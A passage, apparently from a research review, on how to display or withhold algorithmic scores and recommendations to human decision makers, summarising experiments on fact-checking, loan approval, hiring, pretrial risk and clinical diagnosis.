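The designer then uses the curve to predict how accurate people will be with displays that nobody has tried. This assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability a message implies, not on its wording or the mix of scores behind it. For example, people who see 70% must be as accurate when every case behind it scored 70% as when half scored 50% and half scored 90%.

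The assumption holds for a perfect reasoner whose evidence is independent of the algorithm's once the truth is fixed. It can also hold for people who put the wrong weights on the two kinds of evidence, as in the pooling example, and for people who work less hard when the algorithm seems sure. It usually fails when the person's evidence overlaps with the algorithm's. In the extreme case, a person privately knows exactly what the algorithm knows. If the algorithm's score is 50%, this person can only guess and will be right half the time. Now suppose the designer pools cases scored 0% with an equal number scored 100% and displays 50% for all of them. The person knows which cases are which and is always right, even though the displayed probability is still 50%.

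If the assumption holds, the designer can compare all possible disclosure rules by their effect on the displayed probabilities. Pooling replaces several scores with their average. It brings the displayed numbers closer together without changing their overall mean, and mathematicians call the result a mean-preserving contraction. Every honest disclosure rule produces such a contraction of the original scores, and every contraction comes from some rule. If F is the distribution of the algorithm's scores and G is the distribution of the numbers people see, the designer's problem is

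$$\max_{G\,\in\,\mathrm{MPC}(F)}\int_0^1 V(x)\,dG(x)$$

where MPC(F) is the set of all mean-preserving contractions of F. Full disclosure sets G equal to F. With no disclosure, everyone sees only the base rate.

How finely to disclose the score depends on the shape of V. In the experiment described below, people who saw a probability of 24% were an estimated 73% accurate, those who saw 57% were 64% accurate, and those who saw 81% were 79% accurate. Suppose a designer has 42 statements scored 24% and 58 scored 81%. If people see each statement's own score, they should decide correctly on about 76.5% of them (0.42 × 73 + 0.58 × 79). If the designer pools the statements and shows only their average score, 57%, accuracy should fall to 64%. If the curve is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it, pooling never helps and full disclosure is best.

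The best display depends on how people respond to the scores. If confident scores make people stop checking, accuracy may be so poor at moderately confident scores that the designer should pool the middle of the range and disclose only the extremes. If people discount extreme scores most, it may be better to disclose the middle and pool the scores at each end.

The curve also shows which cases to automate, if the law and the organisation allow it. An algorithm that follows its own calibrated score is right with probability x when it answers "true" and 1 − x when it answers "false", so its accuracy is the larger of the two, max(x, 1 − x). A perfect reasoner never does worse than this, because they can always copy the algorithm. Where V(x) is below max(x, 1 − x), people are losing accuracy by overriding the algorithm, and the designer should automate. For example, people were right 79% of the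 time when the score was 81%, so the algorithm should decide those cases, but they were right 64% of the time when it was 57%, so people should decide those.

### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method in two stages, using the first to estimate the curve and the second to check its predictions. Participants recruited online judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Of the 41,969 statements in the database, 65.4% were true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers calibrated its scores. Participants could search the web, which gave them information that the AI lacked. They knew the base rate and that the AI was calibrated, and they learned the right answer after each statement. Each correct answer earned 35 cents, and more accurate probability estimates improved the chance of winning another $20.

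In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's score. They were right 73.5% of the time, about as often as if they had copied the AI (73.3%). But they did much better than the AI when it was uncertain, reaching 62% accuracy where its score was 50%, and worse when its score was below 33% or above 69%. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its score was 50%. This drop in effort was too small to make pooling worthwhile, and the researchers found no evidence against a convex curve.

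The curve therefore implied that the AI should decide the statements it was confident about and that people should judge the rest with the full score shown. The researchers tested five policies in September 2024. A new group of 2,000 people judged 40 statements each, eight under each policy, in random order.

| Policy | Accuracy predicted from the first stage | Accuracy in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
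| AI decides confident cases; people see its score on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people see no individual scores on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see every score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities ("stoplight") | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see no individual scores | 67.3% | 68.9% |

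Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result, and the ranking was close to what the method implied. Some of that accuracy is built in, because the researchers used the AI's expected accuracy in both columns for the statements it decided. The predictions for the two automated policies could therefore be wrong only on the statements left to people. A harder test is how much people gain from seeing the scores when they decide every statement. The first-stage curve predicted a gain of 6.2 points, but the actual gain was about 3.5, because people did better than predicted without the AI and slightly worse than predicted with it. They probably did better than predicted without it because statements on which the AI is confident are also a little easier for people, which violates the key assumption.

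The stoplight policy divides the scores at 40% and 68% and displays the average within each band. Participants saw 24%, 57% or 81%, with no colours or words such as "likely true", to avoid effects of wording. Accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from accuracy with the full score. So little detail was enough because the curve is close to three straight segments, and pooling scores along a straight segment doesn't reduce accuracy. A designer who prefers simple categories can therefore use them in this task with almost no loss of accuracy, but should not expect them to improve decisions.

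Where automation was possible, showing people the score on the uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The benefit came from letting the AI decide its confident cases and people decide the rest, which was 1.6 points better than letting the AI decide everything. A statistical model that combined each person's stated probability with the AI's score in the best way would have reached an estimated 75.3% accuracy. That is barely above the best policy tested, so merging people's estimates with the AI's would have added little.

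### Overconfidence and exaggerated scores

People gave the AI too little influence mainly because they were overconfident in their own research, rather than because they distrusted the AI. Agarwal and colleagues used the answers people gave without the AI to estimate how informative participants' own research was, and then examined how participants combined that research with the score. Participants responded to changes in the score almost as strongly as they should have, but far too strongly to their own findings. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting the slight neglect of the AI.

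In the weighted version of Bayes' rule, these participants gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence a weight of 1.6. The radiologists in the earlier experiment gave the algorithm far too little weight but did not overrate their own evidence. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice, but neither experiment tests this. To estimate the fact-checkers' weights, the researchers also assumed that everybody combines evidence in the same way, and they did not plan this part of the analysis in advance.

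A designer might offset the AI's low influence by exaggerating its scores. If people never noticed, the best exaggeration would display 100% for every score of 75% or more and 0% for every score of 32% or less. The researchers calculate that accuracy would then be 74.7%, nearly as high as under the best policy with automation. But these participants saw the right answer after every statement, and over time people would learn that a displayed 100% is often wrong. Once they had adjusted, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% expected from honest scores, because the exaggeration would hide differences between scores that people could have used.

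### The same curve with a stronger AI

Because V describes people, a designer can combine it with a new AI's scores without running another experiment. Agarwal and colleagues did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, on a sample of 5,000 statements. With web access, the model was right on 86.4% of them. The best policy would still leave 13.9% of the statements to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, but involving them would raise overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

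If people had to decide every statement themselves with the new AI's scores on screen, expected accuracy would be 83.0%, more than three points below the AI alone. With GPT-4o, the same arrangement was slightly more accurate than the AI alone. Overriding confident scores therefore lowers accuracy more when the AI is better. These figures assume that people would respond to a given score from the new AI exactly as they did to the same score from GPT-4o in 2024. They may also understate the new AI's accuracy, because the researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors and found that the database's label was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

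### Coarsening at the decision threshold

Dreyfuss and Hoong view coarse displays more favourably. They start from what they call disagreement regions, the cases in which a biased person and a perfect reasoner would act differently on the same information. In the pooling example, medium scores form such a region for the officer with odds of 1 to 2. The designer can shrink the region by pooling it with neighbouring scores on which the biased person and the perfect reasoner already agree. Dreyfuss and Hoong call their method calibrated coarsening because the designer chooses the category boundaries deliberately, not by round numbers or habit.

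If the designer knew the person's own evidence in each case, a two-message display with a well-chosen boundary would always beat full disclosure for a biased person. This holds for people who give the algorithm too much weight or too little. It requires only mild conditions, such as that a higher score never makes the person more pessimistic.

Designers rarely know what a person has seen in each case, so they need a single boundary for everyone. Moving the boundary switches some cases from "no" to "yes" or the reverse, and it also changes how strong each message is as evidence. If the bank raises the boundary, "yes" becomes stronger evidence for the loan and "no" becomes weaker evidence against it, which changes who will follow the advice.

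Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best boundary is approximately the score at which someone who knew only the score would switch from refusing to approving. That is 50% when wrongly approving is as bad as wrongly refusing, and 80% for the bank in the earlier example. The approximation is good if moving the boundary slightly changes few people's willingness to follow the message, and if those who follow it have much the same evidence on average as everyone else. Both conditions are plausible. Few people, for example, would treat a boundary of 50% differently from one of 52%. The result identifies the best two-message display, but doesn't prove that such a display beats the full score when the designer doesn't know people's own evidence. Dreyfuss and Hoong leave that question to experiments.

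### The experiment with loan specialists

To answer it, they recruited about 150 US loan specialists, 149 of whom completed the experiment in October and November 2024. The specialists averaged 12 years of experience. They reviewed real applications with known outcomes from the lender Home Credit and earned 10 cents for every correct decision. Each application listed details such as income, age, time in the current job and three credit scores. An AI trained on 300,000 applications had all of this information and more, and the specialists knew this.

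After ten practice decisions, each specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions, in random order. In one condition they had no AI, in another they saw the AI's estimated probability of repayment, and in the other three they saw only whether that probability was above or below a boundary of 30%, 50% or 70%. Because the two kinds of mistake cost the same, the recommended boundary under the theory was 50%.

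| Display | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 67.8% |
| Probability from 0 to 100 | 69.8% |
| Yes or no, boundary at 30% | 68.8% |
| Yes or no, boundary at 50% | 73.8% |
| Yes or no, boundary at 70% | 66.6% |

The yes-or-no display at 50% was 4 points better than the full probability and 6 points better than no AI. The 4-point gain has a wide margin of error, from just under 1 point to just over 7, and falls to 2.9 points after adjusting for differences between the applications. The specialists also decided about 3 seconds faster with this display than with the full probability. Yes-or-no displays at the other two boundaries did no better than the full probability, so simplicity alone does not explain the improvement.

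When the specialists saw the full probability, they put too much weight on their own reading of the application. With the boundary at 50%, they generally followed the AI when their own estimate of repayment was between about 40% and 90%, and overrode it only when their estimate was outside that range. Most of the gain came from approving applicants who repaid but whom they would otherwise have refused.

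Following the AI in every case would have given 82% correct decisions. The best display closed only about a third of the accuracy gap between showing the full probability and always following the AI. In this experiment, the specialists' own judgement added no predictive value to the AI's score, so overrides were mistakes on average and higher adherence was a safe goal.

Specialists differed considerably in how they responded to each display, so Dreyfuss and Hoong estimated the effect of giving each person the boundary that suited them best. They predicted a further gain of 2.5 points, with 45% of the specialists moving to a boundary of 30% or 70%, but have not yet reported a test of this. In the fact-checking data, by contrast, tailoring the policies to different groups of participants was predicted to bring almost no gain.

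### Why the two experiments disagree

Coarsening the score helped the loan specialists but made no difference to the fact-checkers. The best explanation is that the fact-checkers had information the AI lacked. Unlike the AI, they could search the web, and their judgements were only weakly correlated with its scores. A fact-checker who finds a relevant Wikipedia page needs to know whether the AI's score is 55% or 95% to decide whether the page should outweigh it. The loan specialists had only their own, less accurate reading of the same application to weigh against the score.

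Agarwal and colleagues provide some direct evidence for this explanation. When people's own judgement adds nothing, the designer only needs to get them to follow the AI, so the researchers redrew their curve using the share of people who agreed with the AI instead of the share who were right. The new curve was not convex, and the best display now had two messages, with the boundary at about 52%. If the goal is agreement, the fact-checkers' behaviour therefore implies the same display that worked for the loan specialists.

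The two theories also make different assumptions. Agarwal and colleagues assume that accuracy depends only on the displayed probability, which is unlikely when the person and the AI have the same information, as in the loan experiment. A curve estimated from loan specialists who saw the full probability might therefore have given the wrong prediction for the yes-or-no display. Dreyfuss and Hoong allow any overlap in information, but their rule for choosing a boundary considers only two-message displays.

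Differences between the participants may also matter. Experienced lenders may resist a precise figure that competes with their own estimate more than members of the public do, although nobody has compared the two groups on the same task. The coarse displays also differed. The fact-checkers saw one of three probabilities and never tried a two-message display, while the specialists saw a "yes" or "no", which is easier to read as an instruction.

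To find out which experiment better matches its own officers, a bank can look at past applicants with the same score and check whether those the officers favoured repaid more often than the others. If they did, the officers know something useful, and showing them the full score lets them combine that knowledge with the algorithm's estimate, as the officer with the job letter did. If not, a yes-or-no display at the bank's cut-off will probably do better. Many real cases fall between the two experiments. A radiologist reads the same image as the algorithm but also knows the patient's history, so neither experiment is enough to decide what the radiologist should see. Dreyfuss and Hoong are now running experiments in which the decision maker has private information.

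### Whether people understand a coarse message

A perfect reasoner can interpret "yes" only by knowing the rule behind it. Some people learn what a message means from experience, and they may learn a few broad messages faster than many precise ones. A new loan officer, for example, will see few applications scored at exactly 70% but hundreds marked "yes". *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025) models a person who judges each message by the past cases in which it appeared. In one example, there are four equally likely situations. Each has a tailored action that works well in that situation and badly in the others, while a safe action works tolerably in all four. A designer who shares the person's aims does better by always recommending the safe action than by using a different message for each situation, because the person has too little experience of each message to use it reliably.

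Coarse messages can also confuse people, as an experiment on recommendations shows. Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024), in *For the ‘Greater Good’*, put 2,600 online participants into groups of four. Each person chose between two options, each with room for exactly two people. If more than two wanted the same option, a random order decided who got it. Participants knew what they would earn from one option, but for the other they knew only the possible amounts and their probabilities. One set of participants then learned their exact earnings from the second option, another received only a recommendation, which a computer had chosen to maximise the group's total earnings, and a third received nothing more.

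In theory, a recommendation can produce better results for the group than full information. People who know their exact earnings will ask for the option that pays them more, even if they gain only one dollar and take a place worth ten to somebody else. If they see only the recommendation, they don't know their exact gain, and following it is still their best guess about what pays most. This works as long as people don't start with a strong preference for one option, in which case the recommendation should have no effect.

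Participants followed the recommendation about 71.5% of the time. Even when following it served both them and the group, they did so less often than the theory requires. Groups with recommendations earned no more than groups with full information. When the recommendation conflicted with their own interest, 38% followed it anyway. A few of them wanted to help the group, but most had misunderstood the game, as their mistakes on a comprehension quiz showed.

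Dasgupta and colleagues studied people competing for limited places, whereas a loan officer judges one application. But like the people in the study, the officer has to infer what a short message means when someone else designed the rule behind it. Before replacing scores with a yes or no, a bank could test how well officers do this, for example by asking them how often applicants marked "refuse" would have repaid.

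## Changing or withholding the recommendation in selected cases

Making a display finer or coarser changes how much detail it gives about the algorithm's assessment, but not the assessment itself. The designer can also recommend a different action from the one the algorithm rates best, or show nothing in some cases. Either change can improve final decisions, but only if the designer correctly predicts how people will respond.

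### Plans that people follow only in part

Suppose a bank recovers 4,000 dollars from a struggling borrower if it keeps collecting the original instalments, as it does now. It would recover 10,000 dollars under a new plan in which the loan officer cuts the instalments in the first month and refinances the loan in the sixth. If the officer takes only one of these steps and otherwise follows current practice, the bank recovers nothing.

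An algorithm that assumes perfect adherence will recommend the plan. But if officers follow only 60% of recommendations at each step, they complete both steps 36% of the time, and the plan recovers 3,600 dollars on average, less than the bank would recover by making no recommendations. The plan is worthwhile only if adherence at each step is above about 63%.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, develop a general theory of this problem. In their model, a person makes a series of decisions, and each action affects both the immediate payoff and the situation the person faces next. The baseline policy, π_base, is what the person does now. The algorithm recommends another policy, π_alg, and the person follows each recommendation with probability θ, the adherence level. The policy that results is a mixture:

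$$\pi_{\text{eff}}=\theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}}+(1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}$$

Designers should look for the π_alg that makes π_eff earn the most. They usually look for the one that would earn the most if people followed it perfectly.

A mixture of a good policy and a mediocre one can perform worse than either. Suppose that in the loan example officers can also decline to start the plan, which leaves the borrower on current practice, and that adherence is the same at all three decisions. Average recovery is then 4,000 dollars at zero adherence, about 3,000 at 37%, 4,000 again at 63%, and 10,000 at 100%. Between zero and about 37% adherence, persuading officers to follow more of the advice lowers average recovery.

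Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any adherence level strictly between zero and 100%, there are problems where recommending the best policy does arbitrarily worse than current practice. This happens when the best policy leads people into situations they seldom meet and handle badly. For example, a doctor may follow advice to start an unfamiliar treatment but then manage it in the old way.

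The designer can find a better recommendation by solving an ordinary planning problem in which each action's consequences are averaged with those of the person's usual action, using weights θ and 1 − θ. The solution never does worse than current practice, because the designer can always recommend what people already do. This remains true if adherence is higher than the designer assumed, so a cautious estimate is enough. The best recommendation changes only at certain levels of adherence. In the loan example, it changes once, at 63% adherence.

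How much the designer loses by ignoring adherence depends on people's existing habits. In one simulation, a machine wears out in eight stages, and the best policy is to start repairs at the fifth. If operators never repair anything by habit, this policy is still the best recommendation when adherence is at least 88%. Below that, recommending it can lose up to 13.3% of the achievable return. If operators already repair a broken machine, the loss is at most 0.5% when adherence is above 35% and about 4% when it is lower.

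Low adherence is common in practice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which a retailer's merchants overrode 71% of an algorithm's recommendations and reduced profitability by 5.8%. They also cite an adjustment at Alibaba, whose warehouse workers often rejected the box size an algorithm recommended. Researchers changed the recommendation for orders where workers were more likely than not to overrule it. Overrides fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

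Another remedy is to present steps that depend on each other as a package. *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares ways of grouping recommendations in 100 randomly generated simulations. Offering all the recommendations as a single package never made performance worse, but it helped much only when people accepted many changes at once. Grouping only the recommendations that depend on each other also never made performance worse, and it helped people who would accept just a few changes. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes an algorithm that can be used without knowing in advance how people will respond. It learns what to recommend from their past actions and outperforms an algorithm that ignores compliance.

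The theory has two limits that matter for the bank's ordinary lending decisions. It assumes that overrides are unrelated to whether the advice is right, so it can't account for an officer who overrides because of a job letter. It also gives no reason to change the advice when each case is a single decision that doesn't affect the next, because imperfect adherence then lowers the average result without changing which recommendation is best. In such cases, the only reason to recommend something else is the effect a recommendation has on the person's decision.

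### When contradicting the advice is costly

One way it can do so is through blame. The earlier example of an officer who faces an inquiry after a bad override follows a model by McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In this model, the person chooses between a safe action, such as refusing a loan, and a risky one, such as granting it. Let c₁ be the cost of refusing a good borrower, c₂ the cost of a bad loan, and Δ the extra cost that officers personally bear if a loan goes bad after they made it against advice. When the algorithm recommends refusal, the officer lends only if

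$$\Pr(\text{default})\le\frac{c_1}{c_1+c_2+\Delta}$$

With the bank's payoffs and a $4,000 penalty, this gives the 89% repayment cut-off in the earlier example. The same model also applies to someone who simply feels a loss more strongly when following the advice would have avoided it.

The penalty makes officers follow recommendations more often but decide worse, because they stop acting on some of what they know. In extreme cases, giving any recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving none. McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that the algorithm should recommend the safe option less often, so that the penalty applies to fewer decisions. They prove this for small penalties, assuming among other things that the decision maker's private information is independent of the algorithm's.

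In their main illustration, the algorithm's estimated risk of default is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The officer has an independent risk estimate with the same spread, and the borrower defaults exactly when the two estimates add up to at least 100%. Given the bank's payoffs, an algorithm deciding alone should lend up to a risk of 20%. When it advises an officer who faces no penalty, it should recommend lending up to a risk of 50%, because splitting the cases evenly gives the officer the most information.

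With the 4,000-dollar penalty, the best cut-off for "lend" moves only from 50% to about 51%, which saves the bank 12 cents per application. Even an unlimited penalty would move it only to 56%. Adding a third message, "no recommendation", for middling risks saves far more, reducing the average loss from mistakes from 205 to 135 dollars per application. In this example, nearly all of that saving comes from having three messages instead of two, because it would still be 67 dollars instead of 69 if officers faced no penalty.

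Officers who see a full score may still treat a high risk as an implied instruction to refuse the loan. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest hiding scores in a band around the cut-off, where the algorithm's recommendation is least certain. A narrow band hides little information because the scores inside it are so similar, and the officer no longer faces a penalty for lending to someone just above the cut-off. The case for a narrow band is much weaker if the penalty grows gradually with the score instead of jumping at the cut-off.

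No experiment in the paper tests these predictions. The fact-checking study offers some indirect support for withholding the recommendation in uncertain cases, since hiding the AI's individual scores on uncertain statements hardly affected accuracy.

### Advice for the people whose decisions will change

In their later paper, McLaughlin and Spiess no longer assume a particular reason why people respond to advice. They describe each case by the decisions the manager would make after seeing "don't hire", "hire", or no recommendation. A manager who complies follows whichever recommendation appears and makes their own choice when there is none. A manager who ignores the advice makes the same choice in all three situations. They rule out two stranger patterns, in which a manager always does the opposite of the advice or reverses their own choice whenever a recommendation appears.

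The designer must still learn what the manager would do unaided in each case and whether the manager would follow a recommendation. A "hire" recommendation changes the outcome only for applicants the manager would otherwise reject but would hire if the algorithm recommended it. The designer therefore needs to know whether those applicants are worth hiring. A predictive algorithm estimates the quality of all applicants with the same profile, who may be worth hiring on average when this smaller group is not, or the reverse.

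The researchers tested this with 1,083 online participants, each of whom made 25 hiring decisions about fictional applicants. Whether an applicant was good depended on the role they had applied for and their personality type, labelled A to E. Participants saw only the role, and the algorithm used only the personality type. Engineering applicants were always good, while 60% of Sales and 40% of Communications applicants were. Participants had a table showing how many applicants of each kind were good, along with a description of their algorithm. They could earn a two-dollar bonus for accuracy but never learned which of their decisions were correct.

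The predictive algorithm recommended hiring a personality type if at least half of its members were good. The complementary algorithm left Engineering applicants out of this calculation, since participants already knew to hire them. Two further algorithms, called triage versions, gave no recommendation for types B and C.

| Algorithm | Says "hire" | Says "don't hire" | Silent | Overrides | Correct decisions |
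|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | All | – | 69.5% |
| Predictive | B, C, D, E | A | – | 19.7% | 76.2% |
| Complementary | B, C, D | A, E | – | 25.6% | 81.6% |
| Triage | D, E | A | B, C | 23.5% | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | D | A, E | B, C | 28.2% | 80.1% |

The predictive and complementary algorithms differ only in their advice on type E applicants. The complementary algorithm advises against them, which is wrong for three of the five. Someone who followed every recommendation would have been right 72% of the time with the complementary algorithm and 76% with the predictive one. But participants usually ignored the advice for Engineering applicants, and most of the other type E applicants were bad. Participants therefore made better decisions with the complementary algorithm, although it was less accurate on its own, and they overrode it more often.

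Withholding recommendations helped less than the theory predicts. A perfect reasoner would have done best with complementary triage, making only one mistake in 25, but participants did no better with it than with the simpler complementary algorithm. Many participants may not have understood how their algorithm worked. Of the 961 who received recommendations, 376 got at least one question about their algorithm wrong. The differences between algorithms were clearer among those who answered every question correctly.

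The designers of this experiment knew exactly what participants knew, but a real employer never knows exactly what its staff know. For employers, McLaughlin and Spiess propose a rule based on the mistakes people make without advice. At the bank, the rule recommends refusing applicants with a given profile if more than 20% of those approved by officers default. It recommends lending to them if more than 80% of those refused by officers would have repaid. Otherwise it gives no recommendation.

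This rule has the best worst-case result under two conditions. People must comply at least as readily when their own choice would have been wrong as when it would have been right, and the algorithm's presence must not make their own choices worse. If the designer suspects that people tend to abandon correct choices to follow the algorithm, it should withhold its recommendation more often. The bank also never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its data are incomplete.

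When applied to the decisions of participants who had no algorithm, the cautious rule recommends hiring types B to E and makes no recommendation for type A. Advising against hiring type E worked best, but the rule misses this because it uses no information about when people comply. An employer could get that information by trying several recommendation rules at random and keeping, for each profile, the one that led to the best outcomes. This works only if people respond to "hire" in the same way whichever rule produced it.

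### The value of disclosure

The same reasoning applies to any information a designer might show, including a score, a test result or an expert report. The value of disclosure in a case is the error rate of people who don't see the information minus the error rate of people who do. It is negative when the information does more harm than good. In this invented example, a bank has 100 applications of three kinds:

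| Applications | Number | Errors without the score | Errors with the score | Value of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 20 | 40% | 15% | +25 points |
| Salaried | 40 | 30% | 20% | +10 points |
| Long-standing customers | 40 | 15% | 22% | −7 points |

Officers make 26 mistakes if they never see the score and about 20 if they always see it. If the bank hides it only for long-standing customers, whom the officers know well, they make 17. If the bank can show only 30 scores, it should show those of the 20 self-employed applicants and 10 of the salaried ones. Officers would then make 20 mistakes, about as many as if they saw all 100 scores.

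Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) prove in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* that this kind of rule is the best possible. If the designer can show the information in at most a share B of cases, they should rank cases by the value of disclosure and show it in the top B, leaving out any with a negative value. This is the same as showing the information whenever its value is at least λ, the larger of zero and the cut-off for the top B. This method predicts accuracy from the features of the case, whereas the curve V(x) from the previous section predicts it from the displayed probability.

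Nobody can directly observe the value of showing information in a case, because a person either sees it or doesn't. The designer therefore needs decisions made with and without the information on similar cases whose right answers are known. Among cases with the same features, whether people saw the information must be as good as random, and every kind of case must appear under both conditions. The two groups of people must also come from the same population. A person's decision must depend only on what they see in that case, not on what the system shows in other cases.

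Errors in the estimated values can make selective disclosure worse than never disclosing, but only by a limited amount. Let ε be the typical size of these errors, measured as a root mean square, and let B̂ be the share of cases in which the estimated rule shows the information. Then

$$\text{extra error compared with never showing}\le\varepsilon\sqrt{\hat B}-\lambda\hat B$$

$$\text{extra error compared with the best rule}\le\varepsilon\sqrt{\hat B+B^*}$$

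where B* is the share in which the best rule would show it. For example, suppose the estimates are typically off by 10 points and the rule shows the score in a quarter of cases. If λ is zero, decisions can be at most 5 points worse than with no scores. Requiring an estimated value of at least 10 points halves that limit to 2.5. If the best rule also shows a quarter of the scores, the estimated rule falls at most about 7 points short of it.

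On existing data, the method improved accuracy by hiding the algorithm's prediction in some cases. People sorting legitimate emails from fraudulent ones were 79% accurate alone and 76% accurate when they always saw the prediction. When the method showed it in at most 30% of cases, they were about 81% accurate. A common alternative, showing the prediction when a case looks hard to classify, never did better than showing nothing, because the prediction doesn't necessarily help in hard cases. In a task of naming objects in blurred photographs, where the prediction was usually useful, people were 77% accurate without it, 85% accurate when they always saw it, and 86% accurate when the method showed it in up to 90% of cases.

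Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two live studies, one on each task, with 545 participants in total. Participants judged 20 items and could get help on at most 6 or 14 of them. Either the learned rule decided when help appeared, or participants asked for it themselves. Accuracy was higher under the learned rule with photographs (80% against 77%), but there was no clear difference with emails (82% against 83%).

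Unrequested advice may be less persuasive. On the emails that the rule would have selected, participants followed 85% of the predictions that appeared automatically and 96% of those they had asked for. But people who ask for help have probably not made up their minds, which alone could explain the gap. If participants had followed every prediction that the rule showed them, their accuracy would have been 85%. The live studies had no group that always or never saw the predictions, so they don't show whether selective disclosure beats either simpler policy.

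### Advice that depends on the person's own answer

A system can better decide when to show a recommendation if it knows what the person already thinks. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) describes a system that asks for the person's judgement first, then shows the algorithm's estimate only if it is likely to be more accurate than that judgement. Noti and Chen trained the system on 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made in an earlier experiment.

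In the test, 1,096 online participants each judged 50 real defendants, estimating the chance that each defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. In every group, participants first gave their own estimate. The quadratic score in the table is one minus the squared error, so a perfect forecaster would score 1.

| When the algorithm's estimate appeared | Quadratic score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
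| In random cases | 0.755 |
| Always | 0.770 |
| When the learned rule predicted it would help | 0.781 |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.825 |
| (Algorithm alone) | about 0.80 |

The learned rule showed the estimate in 37% of cases and was right about whether to show it 74% of the time. It beat always showing the estimate by a small but statistically significant margin. Showing the estimate in random cases did worse than always showing it, so withholding it didn't help by itself. For the group in the fifth row, the system used the true outcomes to decide when to show the estimate, so no real system could reach that group's score.

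All these scores are modest. About a third of the defendants broke their terms, so a participant who answered 30% for everybody would have scored about 0.78, the same as people with the learned rule. Noti and Chen also report a linear score, on which people with the learned rule beat the algorithm, 0.62 to about 0.60. But extreme answers do better on that score, and answering zero for every defendant would have scored 0.67. The comparison between groups is informative, but the experiment is weak evidence that selective advice makes people good at this task.

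The learned rule also led participants to wrongly class fewer defendants as high risk but more as low risk. When estimates above 30% are counted as high risk, participants misclassed 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms, down from 38% with constant advice, and 51% of those who broke their terms, up from 42%. A court that worries more about missed offences than about needless detention might prefer constant advice, despite its lower average score.

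Participants were more likely to follow advice when they got it less often. Among those who got advice in random cases, the correlation between how often they received it and how often they adopted it was −0.23. People copied the algorithm's estimate exactly about 70% of the time when advice was occasional and 31% of the time when it was constant, although the groups differed in other ways too. Constant advice also led people to imitate the algorithm, which never put the risk at zero. Participants without advice did so in about a tenth of cases, and those estimates were more accurate than their estimates were on average. People who always saw the algorithm's estimates almost stopped giving zeros, while those advised under the learned rule continued to give them.

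### How people respond to silence

The effect of withholding some advice seems to depend on how knowledgeable people consider themselves. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, randomly assigned people making personal finance decisions to an AI that always gave advice or to one that sometimes declined to. They chose at random the cases in which the AI declined and kept the quality of the advice the same, so any difference came from how people reacted to an AI that sometimes gave no advice. People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice they received from this AI, while those who did not tended to accept less.

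Participants' reports suggest that this happens because people who trust their own judgement get tired of reconciling it with the AI's, and cases without advice give them a break. When they received advice constantly, they accepted less of it as the session went on, even though it was always sound. People who are unsure what to do, by contrast, have to decide alone when the AI gives no advice, and they also wonder why it gave none. A bank that hides scores in some cases might therefore make its senior officers more receptive to the scores it does show, and its trainees less receptive.

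These reactions undermine a common way of evaluating selective systems. Researchers often simulate the decisions people would make when the algorithm withholds its recommendation by using decisions people made without any algorithm. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two are the same in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They recruited 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states to make diagnosis and treatment decisions from descriptions of 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure.

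The condition has three common causes, pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient can have any combination of them. Each needs its own treatment. An AI scored each cause from 0 to 100. Every clinician treated three patients without the AI and then six with it. For three of those six, the AI had made at least one potentially harmful prediction. One group of clinicians saw all the predictions. For the other group, the researchers replaced the wrong predictions with a message that the model "defers to you", but still showed the AI's other predictions for the same patient. They also hid some correct predictions, about 11% of all those hidden, to imitate an imperfect system.

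The results below cover only the diagnoses on which the AI's prediction was wrong or the system would have hidden it.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Seeing the wrong predictions reduced accuracy by 12 points. Hiding them restored only 5 points, not the 12 that would have been assumed in a simulation, though the remaining gap of 7 points is not statistically significant. Hiding the predictions brought overtreatment back to its original level but did not reduce undertreatment, which stayed significantly higher than without the AI. For these patients, a missed treatment may well be more dangerous than an unnecessary one.

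When the AI showed nothing for a disease, clinicians may have assumed that the patient didn't have it. The researchers had tried to prevent this by making them confirm, before continuing, that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The causes still on the screen may also have come to mind more easily than the hidden ones. Clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the AI showed only some of its output than when it showed everything or was absent.

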